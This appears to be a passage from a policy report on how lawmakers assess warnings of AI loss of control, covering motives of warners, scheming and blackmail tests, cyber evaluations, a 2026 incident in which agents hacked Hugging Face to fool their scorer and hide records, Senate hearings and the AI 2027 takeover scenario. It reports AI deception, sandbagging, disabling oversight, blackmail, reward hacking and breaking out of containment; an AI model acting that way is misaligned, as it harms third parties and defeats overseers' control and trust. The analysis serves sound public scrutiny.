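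When parliamentarians raise the same suspicion about company heads, García Martínez answers that scientists with no such financial interest have issued similar warnings, that Hinton left Google so he could speak freely, and that some employees have given up shares worth millions of dollars to speak out.

Coxon seems a strong example of the second answer. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has some financial interest because he holds shares in OpenAI, although the pause and regulation that his warning encouraged would probably make those shares less valuable. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes his warning but no evidence that it is correct, since people also give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs.

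Agreement among independent scientists counts for more, but it is easy to overstate. At Sanders's event in April 2026, Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger and two Chinese academics, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, all agreed that prominent warnings such as Hinton's were not exaggerated. The two Chinese academics have no obvious reason to care about an American company's share price, but Sanders had picked the panel. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) also shows that the speakers did not all share one threat model. Tegmark feared that companies would build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Zeng thought that today's systems already pose catastrophic risks, because people overestimate how much the systems understand.

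### Why do they keep building it?

Many people doubt the warnings because the companies that give them have not stopped developing AI. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, recalls that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them observed it, so he suspects they had another purpose.

Coxon offers a different explanation in RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He says people at Anthropic believe that no other company will behave responsibly, so Anthropic has to build the technology itself despite the risk. Stanciuc calls this a trap and rejects the charge of hypocrisy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive sincerely believes this reasoning or merely finds it convenient, because either executive would keep building.

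Yet if companies carry on despite their own warnings, that is some evidence that competition drives deployment, which is the fourth step of the loss-of-control argument. This is true even if the executives don't believe the warnings. A policymaker who completely distrusts the companies could therefore still come to think the danger is more likely, and would also have good reason not to rely on their voluntary promises.

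### Who benefits from the rules?

Kayser-Bril's larger charge is that AI companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation of the harm they already do. He argues that they have found a better method than twentieth-century tobacco firms, which answered evidence against their product by calling for more research. In 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU's AI Act threatened profits. Talk of future catastrophe, he says, made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control their creations. He adds that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months after her speech.

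His evidence is motive and timing. He thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it than agreed on a strategy. He also observes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this to show how new the AI companies' approach is, but it could equally suggest that frightening people is normally bad for business. AlgorithmWatch has an interest of its own, because the issues it works on compete with extinction risk for politicians' attention.

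A related worry is that safety rules protect the leading companies, because a large firm can pay for licences, audits and mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor can. That is a good reason to check who proposed a rule and who could afford to comply with it. The worry does not apply well to a measure such as Sanders's pause, which would stop the leading companies first. Even if a licence were badly designed, that would have no bearing on whether AI systems could escape control.

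### Who pays the advisers?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the findings, said the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows were directly influencing AI policy. Critics feared that the funder's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that donors from the same circle, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were also funding several new think tanks, some of which wanted limits on advanced AI models.

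US law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of people who work in government. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows under this arrangement, says its programme does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes this defence, but also cites a critic who calls the arrangement a conflict of interest, in which the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress".

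Donors could shape policy even if every fellow were honest. If they mostly fund people who already worry about catastrophe, an office that relies on them may never hear a good objection. The office can correct for this by asking who pays its advisers and by inviting someone who disagrees, such as a philosopher who rejects the third step. Turning the fellows away would create a different bias, because company lobbyists would still offer help.

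### When the speaker's motives matter

A speaker's motives matter to the extent that listeners have to take his word. Hubinger gave his 10 percent estimate without a calculation that anyone could inspect, so any doubt about his judgement or interests counts fully against it. To examine the claim that a capable system has reason to resist correction, however, people don't need to know who made it, and Thorstad's objection to that claim would be just as strong if AI companies had no financial interests.

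Many factual claims fall somewhere in between. Coxon told Mills that AI models recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. A lawmaker who distrusts Coxon can check this claim against Bengio and colleagues, who also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

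A company's claims about an unreleased model are much harder to check. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every developer of the most advanced models, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Outside auditors with access to unreleased models could confirm or contradict the companies' claims. But if the companies choose and pay those auditors, lawmakers will have reason to ask about the auditors' motives too.

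## Do demonstrations, tests and real incidents explain the danger?

A policymaker who distrusts everyone who warns about AI can still look at what AI systems do. Researchers have staged tests for officials since 2023, and since July 2026 officials have also had a real incident to examine. But the same behaviour can support claims of very different strength: that a system can do something harmful, that it tends to do it without being asked, or that it would do it in ordinary use with serious results. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it proved another.

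*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a system's capability, which is what it is able to do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to attempt. One system might try to stop a researcher from switching it off but lack the ability to succeed. Another might be able to do this easily but try only when told to. A government would respond to them differently. If a system is capable of harm but not inclined to cause it, the main question is who can get access to it. If it is inclined to cause harm, its developer needs to change how it trains and monitors the system, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

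### Staged tests, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce showed an AI system that broke the law and lied about it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built the demonstration around GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. In the scenario, described in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, GPT-4 played a trader at a fictitious investment firm. Employees told it that the firm was struggling, gave it a confidential tip about a coming merger, and explained that trading on such a tip was illegal. GPT-4 acknowledged this, but after another message about the firm's poor finances, it bought shares based on the tip. When asked, it denied having used the tip.

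Everything happened in a simulation, so no real money was involved. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that the behaviour occurred consistently and that the model sometimes repeated the lie when questioned directly. Nobody had told the model to lie, so it was not simply following instructions.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had to look for a scenario that produced the behaviour, that models wouldn't act this way in most situations, and that the lie was "more of an accident" than a plot. The trade publication Computing covered the same work under the headline *Rogue AIs' risk to humanity now demonstrated, claim researchers*, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks.

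Apollo said that increasingly capable AI systems that deceive their overseers could lead to a loss of human control. But the demonstration could not show how a lie about a share purchase would lead to that outcome. A minister in the audience would have had to work out the missing steps or hear them from someone else.

In Apollo's next well-known study, in 2024, researchers described situations to models and looked for "in-context scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers do not share. They reported the behaviour in five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one test, which Summerfield and colleagues describe, the researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something different, and had the chance to disable an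 oversight mechanism, which models sometimes did.

In another test from the same study, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This result is more worrying for governments than the transport test's, because they increasingly rely on evaluations to find out what a model can do.

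In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail. The model acted as an assistant in a fictional company and learned from an email that an employee was having an affair with a colleague. It used this to pressure someone who stood in the way of its assigned objective. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put the model under strong pressure. The rate of blackmail in this test would therefore measure how models behave under those conditions, and policymakers could not use it to estimate how often an office assistant built on the same model would threaten its users.

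In July 2026, Apollo Research said that visible forms of misbehaviour were dropping in the most advanced models, but it questioned whether the models had become safer. Its researchers found that when companies train their products with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the models become more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. A model like that could pass a test because it shares its developers' aims or because it has worked out what the grader is looking for. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so an official who asks to see the blackmail demonstration repeated on this year's model may see nothing alarming and learn very little about whether the model is safe.

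### What chimpanzees have to do with it

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

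Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats some of these mistakes. They criticize its anecdotes, missing comparisons, vague theories, and use of words such as "pretending" that assume a humanlike mind. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the British government on AI risk, so they are hard to dismiss as industry lobbyists or as people who have not thought about catastrophe.

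Their best argument concerns conflicting instructions. In some tests, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down, so it has to disobey one of the instructions. Suppose they instead told a model to recommend one dessert and then said another was better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would call this a threat to humanity, yet the experiment would have the same structure. Researchers could run a harmless version like this alongside the shutdown test and compare the results. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the model was resisting shutdown or was merely confused by its instructions.

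A widely cited study of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately hides its abilities, has a similar weakness. The researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it gave more wrong answers. This shows that models are able to underperform when told to, but the researchers also warned governments that evaluations may not be trustworthy. The warning may be justified, though the experiment also fits the much less alarming explanation that models usually follow instructions.

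The critics also describe how a story can lose its context before it reaches the public. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The New York Times retold the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Readers rarely learned that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website because the model could not browse. Anyone who knew those two facts could challenge a legislator who repeated the story in a debate.

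Researchers who run such tests reply that they only need to show that a behaviour is possible. The paper behind the insider-trading demonstration draws no conclusions about how likely the behaviour is in practice and offers a single example as an "existence proof". One example is enough to refute a company that claims its training has ruled such behaviour out. Similarly, an engineer who finds one way to make a car's brakes fail has given the manufacturer something to investigate, even if it took her months to find it. But before recalling every car, the manufacturer would want to know how often drivers meet the conditions that cause the failure.

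So the reply succeeds, but only for claims about what a system can do. It doesn't help an advocate who tells a minister that AI systems "scheme against their developers", because that sounds like a claim about what they usually do. The objection has limits too. Nobody asked GPT-4 to lie about its trade, so obedience only partly explains why it did. And Summerfield and colleagues don't call scheming impossible, or even unlikely, in future systems. They accept that imperfect rewards can produce unwanted goals and that models are trained on many accounts of human scheming, and they ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously. They wrote a year before some much stronger evidence appeared.

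### A test that officials understood

The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

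The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, that no earlier model had completed.

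These figures measure only capability. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so they learned nothing about what it would do unprompted. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which is why the institute does not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation, note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it does not refute the test results, because a catastrophe also requires an attacker, a vulnerable target and a way for the damage to spread.

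Congress took an interest in this kind of evidence. In June 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on advanced AI. In his written testimony, Meserole (2026), head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, cited the institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview. The committee's majority summarized the hearing as being about secure networks and American leadership in technology (House Homeland Security Committee, *ICYMI*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025, to play a central part in dealing with AI risks.

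Members of a cybersecurity subcommittee already have a threat model for hacking, with an attacker, a route and a victim, so they can see without explanation why the new result, that software can take over a company's network, matters. The June hearing therefore does not support the general claim, made by some advocates, that a failed evaluation means little to officials who were never told why it matters.

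Other results would fit much less well. If a test found that a model could copy itself to another computer, an official might reasonably see this as ordinary file copying. The copies would let the system keep running after its developer switched off the original, but the finding is alarming only to someone who knows the fifth step of the loss-of-control argument. Similarly, if a model became able to do most of an AI researcher's work, this would sound like excellent news for the economy to an official who hadn't heard the idea that AI could speed up its own development. The advocates' claim is therefore plausible for the evaluations that bear most directly on loss of control, but nobody seems to have tested it by showing officials the same result with and without an explanation.

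### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 come closer to such a test, because officials learned of a serious failure before most of them had heard a detailed explanation of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack and had weakened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse hacking requests. It had meant to keep the many thousands of agents involved isolated from one another and from the internet.

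METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and that the agents given these tasks were usually the ones that started looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of finding a trick that would earn all of them a passing score, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face.

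According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a general way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, had instead said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

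The correction matters because a thief who wants an answer key has no further use for the building once he has it, whereas a system trying to obtain a good score has a reason to interfere with whatever produces the score. That could include people, if they do the judging. The incident fits the second and third steps of the loss-of-control argument. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve hacking problems, but many of them pursued a passing grade, and in doing so gathered information, tried to gain access to more systems and worked on hiding what they had done.

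But Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their deception was mostly aimed at the scorer. These motives are inferred from what the agents wrote, so the warning about reading human intentions into machines applies here too, although thousands of messages about fooling a scorer are much better evidence than a single striking anecdote.

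METR acknowledges weaknesses in its account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered, while drafting and editing, whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions and has published enough detail for others to challenge them.

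The figure of 700 should not be read as the rate at which AI agents commit crimes, because the agents influenced one another and came from a much larger group, and many had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. An internal model that OpenAI had not released accounted for most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model involved, accounted for about 5 percent. The tendency to cheat in ways that cross real boundaries is not limited to this experiment, however. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* says that Anthropic and Meta have since reported breaches by their own agents, and The Decoder mentions dozens more incidents that METR documented across the major companies.

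| Evidence | Can a system do it? | Does it tend to do it? | Would it do it in ordinary use, with serious results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, 2023 | Yes, in a simulation | Under pressure, in a scenario that researchers had searched for | No evidence |
| In-context scheming, 2024 | Yes, in a simulation | Unclear, because of forceful or conflicting instructions | No evidence |
| Blackmail, 2025 | Yes, in a simulation | Unclear, because the scenario left few alternatives | No evidence |
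| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, on weakly defended simulated networks | No evidence, since testers told it to attack | No evidence |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, against a real company | Yes, for many agents whose tasks were impossible | In part: the victim was real, but the agents were in a hacking test with weakened safeguards |

The incident provides the least evidence about the last step of the argument, that people cannot regain control. The activity METR studied died down within days as many agents' runs ended. According to Greenblatt, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on for longer, but nobody has suggested that it could not have been stopped. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in METR's report and still expect people to stay in control.

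### How officials described it

Officials first treated the break-in as a matter for cybersecurity. On 23 July, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring "a cybersecurity incident". OpenAI had encouraged this reading by calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hendrix (2026) notes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers thought the phrase shifted blame from the company's executives and engineers to its AI. By late August, as Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, the company was attributing the breach to a systemic failure of alignment as well as security, so its explanation now included the behaviour of its models.

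Senators began to link the incident to human extinction in the second week of September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce an investigation of the hack and of what he called "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". In the letter, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, attributes that figure only to Evan Hubinger. Hawley also asked what would happen if agents broke into banks or utilities, and who would be liable.

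The passages of the letter that the press quoted contain an incident and a probability, but no explanation of how agents that cheat on a test might one day kill people. Hawley may know the explanation, and a letter demanding documents is an odd place for it, but his practical questions were about damage to infrastructure and who pays for that damage.

Other lawmakers drew different conclusions from the same events. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models (Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the break-in when they announced their bill to pause advanced AI, and Casar said AI models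 had become too powerful for anyone to control properly.

The timing suggests that people needed someone to explain what the hack meant. It became public in July, but the talk of extinction followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. LaCasse relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, and that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. If they are right, Coxon's statement of his fears did more to start that bill than the actions of 700 agents. The delay may also have occurred because METR and OpenAI did not publish their findings until two weeks before Coxon resigned.

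On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses explained much more than speakers had at the House roundtable in April, where a member who asked about AI destroying humanity received little more than a denial. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the attack grew out of a more ambitious effort by the agents to cheat and hide the cheating. Hobbhahn, who in 2023 had been reassured by how hard deception was to find, now said that researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people, and called these incidents "our warning shots". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors.

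Liu reports that the senators mostly raised problems that legislators already know how to discuss. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, supported strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Liability is a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident, which had an identifiable victim and a limited loss, and the prospect of paying might make companies more careful. It is a weaker response to the harm Hubinger described, because that would leave no court and nobody to compensate.

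Kurt Gaudette, a cybersecurity executive, told the senators that someone had used AI to attack a water utility in the Mexican city of Monterrey. The AI guided the attacker towards the controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default ones. This is a different threat model from the rest of the hearing, because a person was using AI as a tool and ordinary precautions by the target were enough. Changing a utility's passwords would not address the threat from agents that decide for themselves to attack a company while their developer believes they are isolated.

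When the witnesses discussed AI that improves AI, the senators brought up China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that restraint would let China get ahead. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors its own internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. A senator could understand the argument about the danger and still think that losing to China would be worse.

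Gallego came closest to asking about the mechanism of loss of control. He asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, which they could not fully understand. Gallego also heard that there was no reliable way to monitor such a system. METR had relied largely on the agents' reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face, so if that reasoning became unreadable, a future investigator might not be able to give Congress even that much of an explanation.

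Lawmakers had plainly learned from the incident that AI systems can act outside their developers' instructions. There is much less sign that they learned why a more capable system might do so in a way that people could not reverse. This is partly because Congress divides its work by subject, so a subcommittee on disaster management or cybersecurity will ask about that subject, whatever its members privately understand. Press reports of a hearing also quote only a few sentences from each member.

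It can be reasonable to treat such an incident as a cybersecurity problem. The access Van Hollen requested would help officials study agents that escape their developers as well as agents that criminals use. But cybersecurity agencies mostly defend networks against outsiders. Hobbhahn asked for independent tests during a model's training, closer monitoring inside the companies, and limits on practices that make a model's reasoning unreadable. A legislator who treats the break-in as hacking has little reason to ask for any of these measures.

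## What do scenarios, exercises and analogies add?

No AI system has ever permanently taken power from people, so the break-in at Hugging Face could not show senators how a more capable system might do so. Anyone who wants to explain it has to describe it in advance. A scenario sets out the events in causal order, an exercise has officials practise the decisions, and an analogy applies to AI a rule they already accept in another field.

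### AI 2027

The non-profit AI Futures Project published the best-known scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later testified at the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing. His co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) list trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among the sources for *The AI 2027 Report*, which took more than a year to produce. They forecast the growth of computing power early and built the story around it. Their forecasts of when AI would automate research came later and changed the story less, because moving its events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text. Scott Alexander, a blogger, redrafted the story to make it more engaging.

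In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the trained model, which narrows the American lead. Within about a year, using AI to improve AI has produced superintelligent systems with goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company representatives votes on whether to slow down.

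If the committee votes to carry on, the AI systems design successors that share their goals. Companies and governments adopt these successors because they are so capable and any country that refuses will fall behind, and robots build more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AI systems, unaware that neither system serves its own country's interests. By 2030 people still formally approve decisions but control almost nothing, and the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down, switches to a safer method and narrowly succeeds, though a few people may end up with most of the power. Lifland recalls that the team tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but could not make it realistic.

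AI 2027 fills the largest gap in Bourgon's 2023 statement to the Senate, which did not explain how an AI system would defeat attempts to stop it. In the scenario, the AI hardly needs to defeat any, because people hand over control one office and factory at a time. A senator can ask which of these handovers a real government would allow, or whether anyone could build so many robots in two years.

The authors do not believe every detail of the scenario. Lifland gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI acquires. Readers are most likely to remember the AI killing everyone, but he thinks this is less than 50 percent likely even if AI took over in this way, because keeping people alive would require very little of it.

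### What readers took from it

*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an episode page from 80,000 Hours, claims that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. One of them was the US vice president, JD Vance. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a New York Times interview released on 21 May 2025, he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to Kokotajlo. He added that he was worried about "this stuff", meaning dangers including the collapse of cybersecurity and teenagers' relationships with chatbots.

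The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He took the question seriously, but his answer left out part of AI 2027's plot. In the scenario, the race gives both countries AI that neither controls, so winning would not protect either of them. Vance may have rejected that part or forgotten it. American politicians also worried about losing to China long before AI 2027, so the interview isn't evidence that the scenario changed his mind about anything.

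Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, also takes scenarios like AI 2027 seriously, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. Yet he favours managed competition with China over an arms race or a grand bargain.

Lifland was pleased with the reception of AI 2027 but thought people focused too much on the year in its title, which was already earlier than Kokotajlo's own median forecast when the scenario was published. Lifland guesses that people who came to AI safety through AI 2027 have a clearer threat model than those who came by other routes, but he has no measurements to support this. He was also disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios.

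### How its predictions did

Readers can check a scenario with dates and figures against later events, which they cannot do with a general warning. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the project's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

| Subject | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
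| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI personal assistants | Impressive in advertisements, but not widely used | Correct, in the team's judgement |

The team found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The team has since moved its forecasts of when AI will match human experts somewhat later.

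The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depend on the method of calculation. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent, but the team distrusts that figure because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error.

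The grades also cover only the scenario's early, undramatic events. They support the claim that AI is advancing quickly, though more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. They provide almost no evidence about whether advanced systems will acquire goals of their own and take control. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* comments that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

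### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A well-told sequence of events can persuade even professional forecasters. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment in which one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so the first group had no reason to read its own as "a suspension without an invasion".

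The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. A scenario about AI works the same way. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that people will lose control of AI by 2040.

| What happens | Share of the cases in the row above | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | – | 20% |
| They lose it during a race between the United States and China | One half | 10% |
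| China also steals the leading model | One fifth | 2% |
| The AI also kills most people with a biological weapon | One quarter | 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but any others would also fall as details are added. Each new detail makes the story easier to picture, yet the full version is 40 times less likely than the plain claim at the top. Critics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the plain claim because one detail is wrong. Proving that China could never steal the model would remove only 2 of the minister's 20 percentage points.

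The forecasters' answers may also have had a partly reasonable cause. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If someone had mentioned it, they could sensibly have raised their estimate of a break in relations, though never above the true chance of a break by any route. Similarly, a minister who had no idea how software could take power may have good reason to think loss of control more likely after reading AI 2027. She should still estimate the likelihood of the general outcome separately from the likelihood of this particular version.

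A realistic scenario has to include some events that are individually unlikely. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing very strange will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over five years is about 84 percent. Lifland acknowledges that each unlikely event in a scenario gives critics something to attack.

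### Diagrams and sets of scenarios

Chin offers pathway modelling as a plainer alternative to stories. It begins with a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, and traces how the hazard leads to an event and then to a consequence. Chin draws a flowchart for each of six risks and pairs each with a historical episode. Four of the six are shown here.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Historical comparison |
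|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | A model with the relevant abilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people |
| Cyberattack | A model that can attack computer systems | An attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations | Stuxnet, malware that reportedly ruined 1,000 Iranian centrifuges |
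| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent system | It makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction | The 1973 military coup in Chile |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | It displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy | The 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices |

An official can point to any arrow in such a chart and ask why the next box follows. The charts have no characters, plot details or dates to distract from the reasoning, but they are much harder to remember than a story. They also include no probabilities, so an official cannot use them to decide which risk to fund first.

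The historical comparisons need as much scrutiny as the arrows. The Chilean coup shows that a powerful group can plan in secret and overthrow a government that cannot easily resist. But Chile's armed forces already had soldiers and weapons, and a doubtful listener wants to know how an AI system would get the equivalent. The flash crash happened because trading algorithms reacted to one another in ways nobody had foreseen. But share prices recovered in less than half an hour, so the crash is a poor guide to an irreversible loss of autonomy.

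Governments often prepare for several futures at once, which makes it harder to mistake one scenario for a prediction. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials first developed in 2023 to help policymakers plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote five scenarios for the next decade. A minister can test a proposed law against all five to see whether it would help in more than one.

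A set of scenarios still can't prove what will happen. The think tank's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, reports that society changes significantly in all five scenarios. But the think tank chose those five, and could have left out a sixth in which little changes. Its separate claim that existing AI systems could transform a great deal without further breakthroughs supports the headline better, because people can check that claim against evidence.

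Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. The scenario could help an official who understands the danger but cannot imagine a remedy. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that it would persuade politicians, because they found much of it too "out there".

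### Exercises

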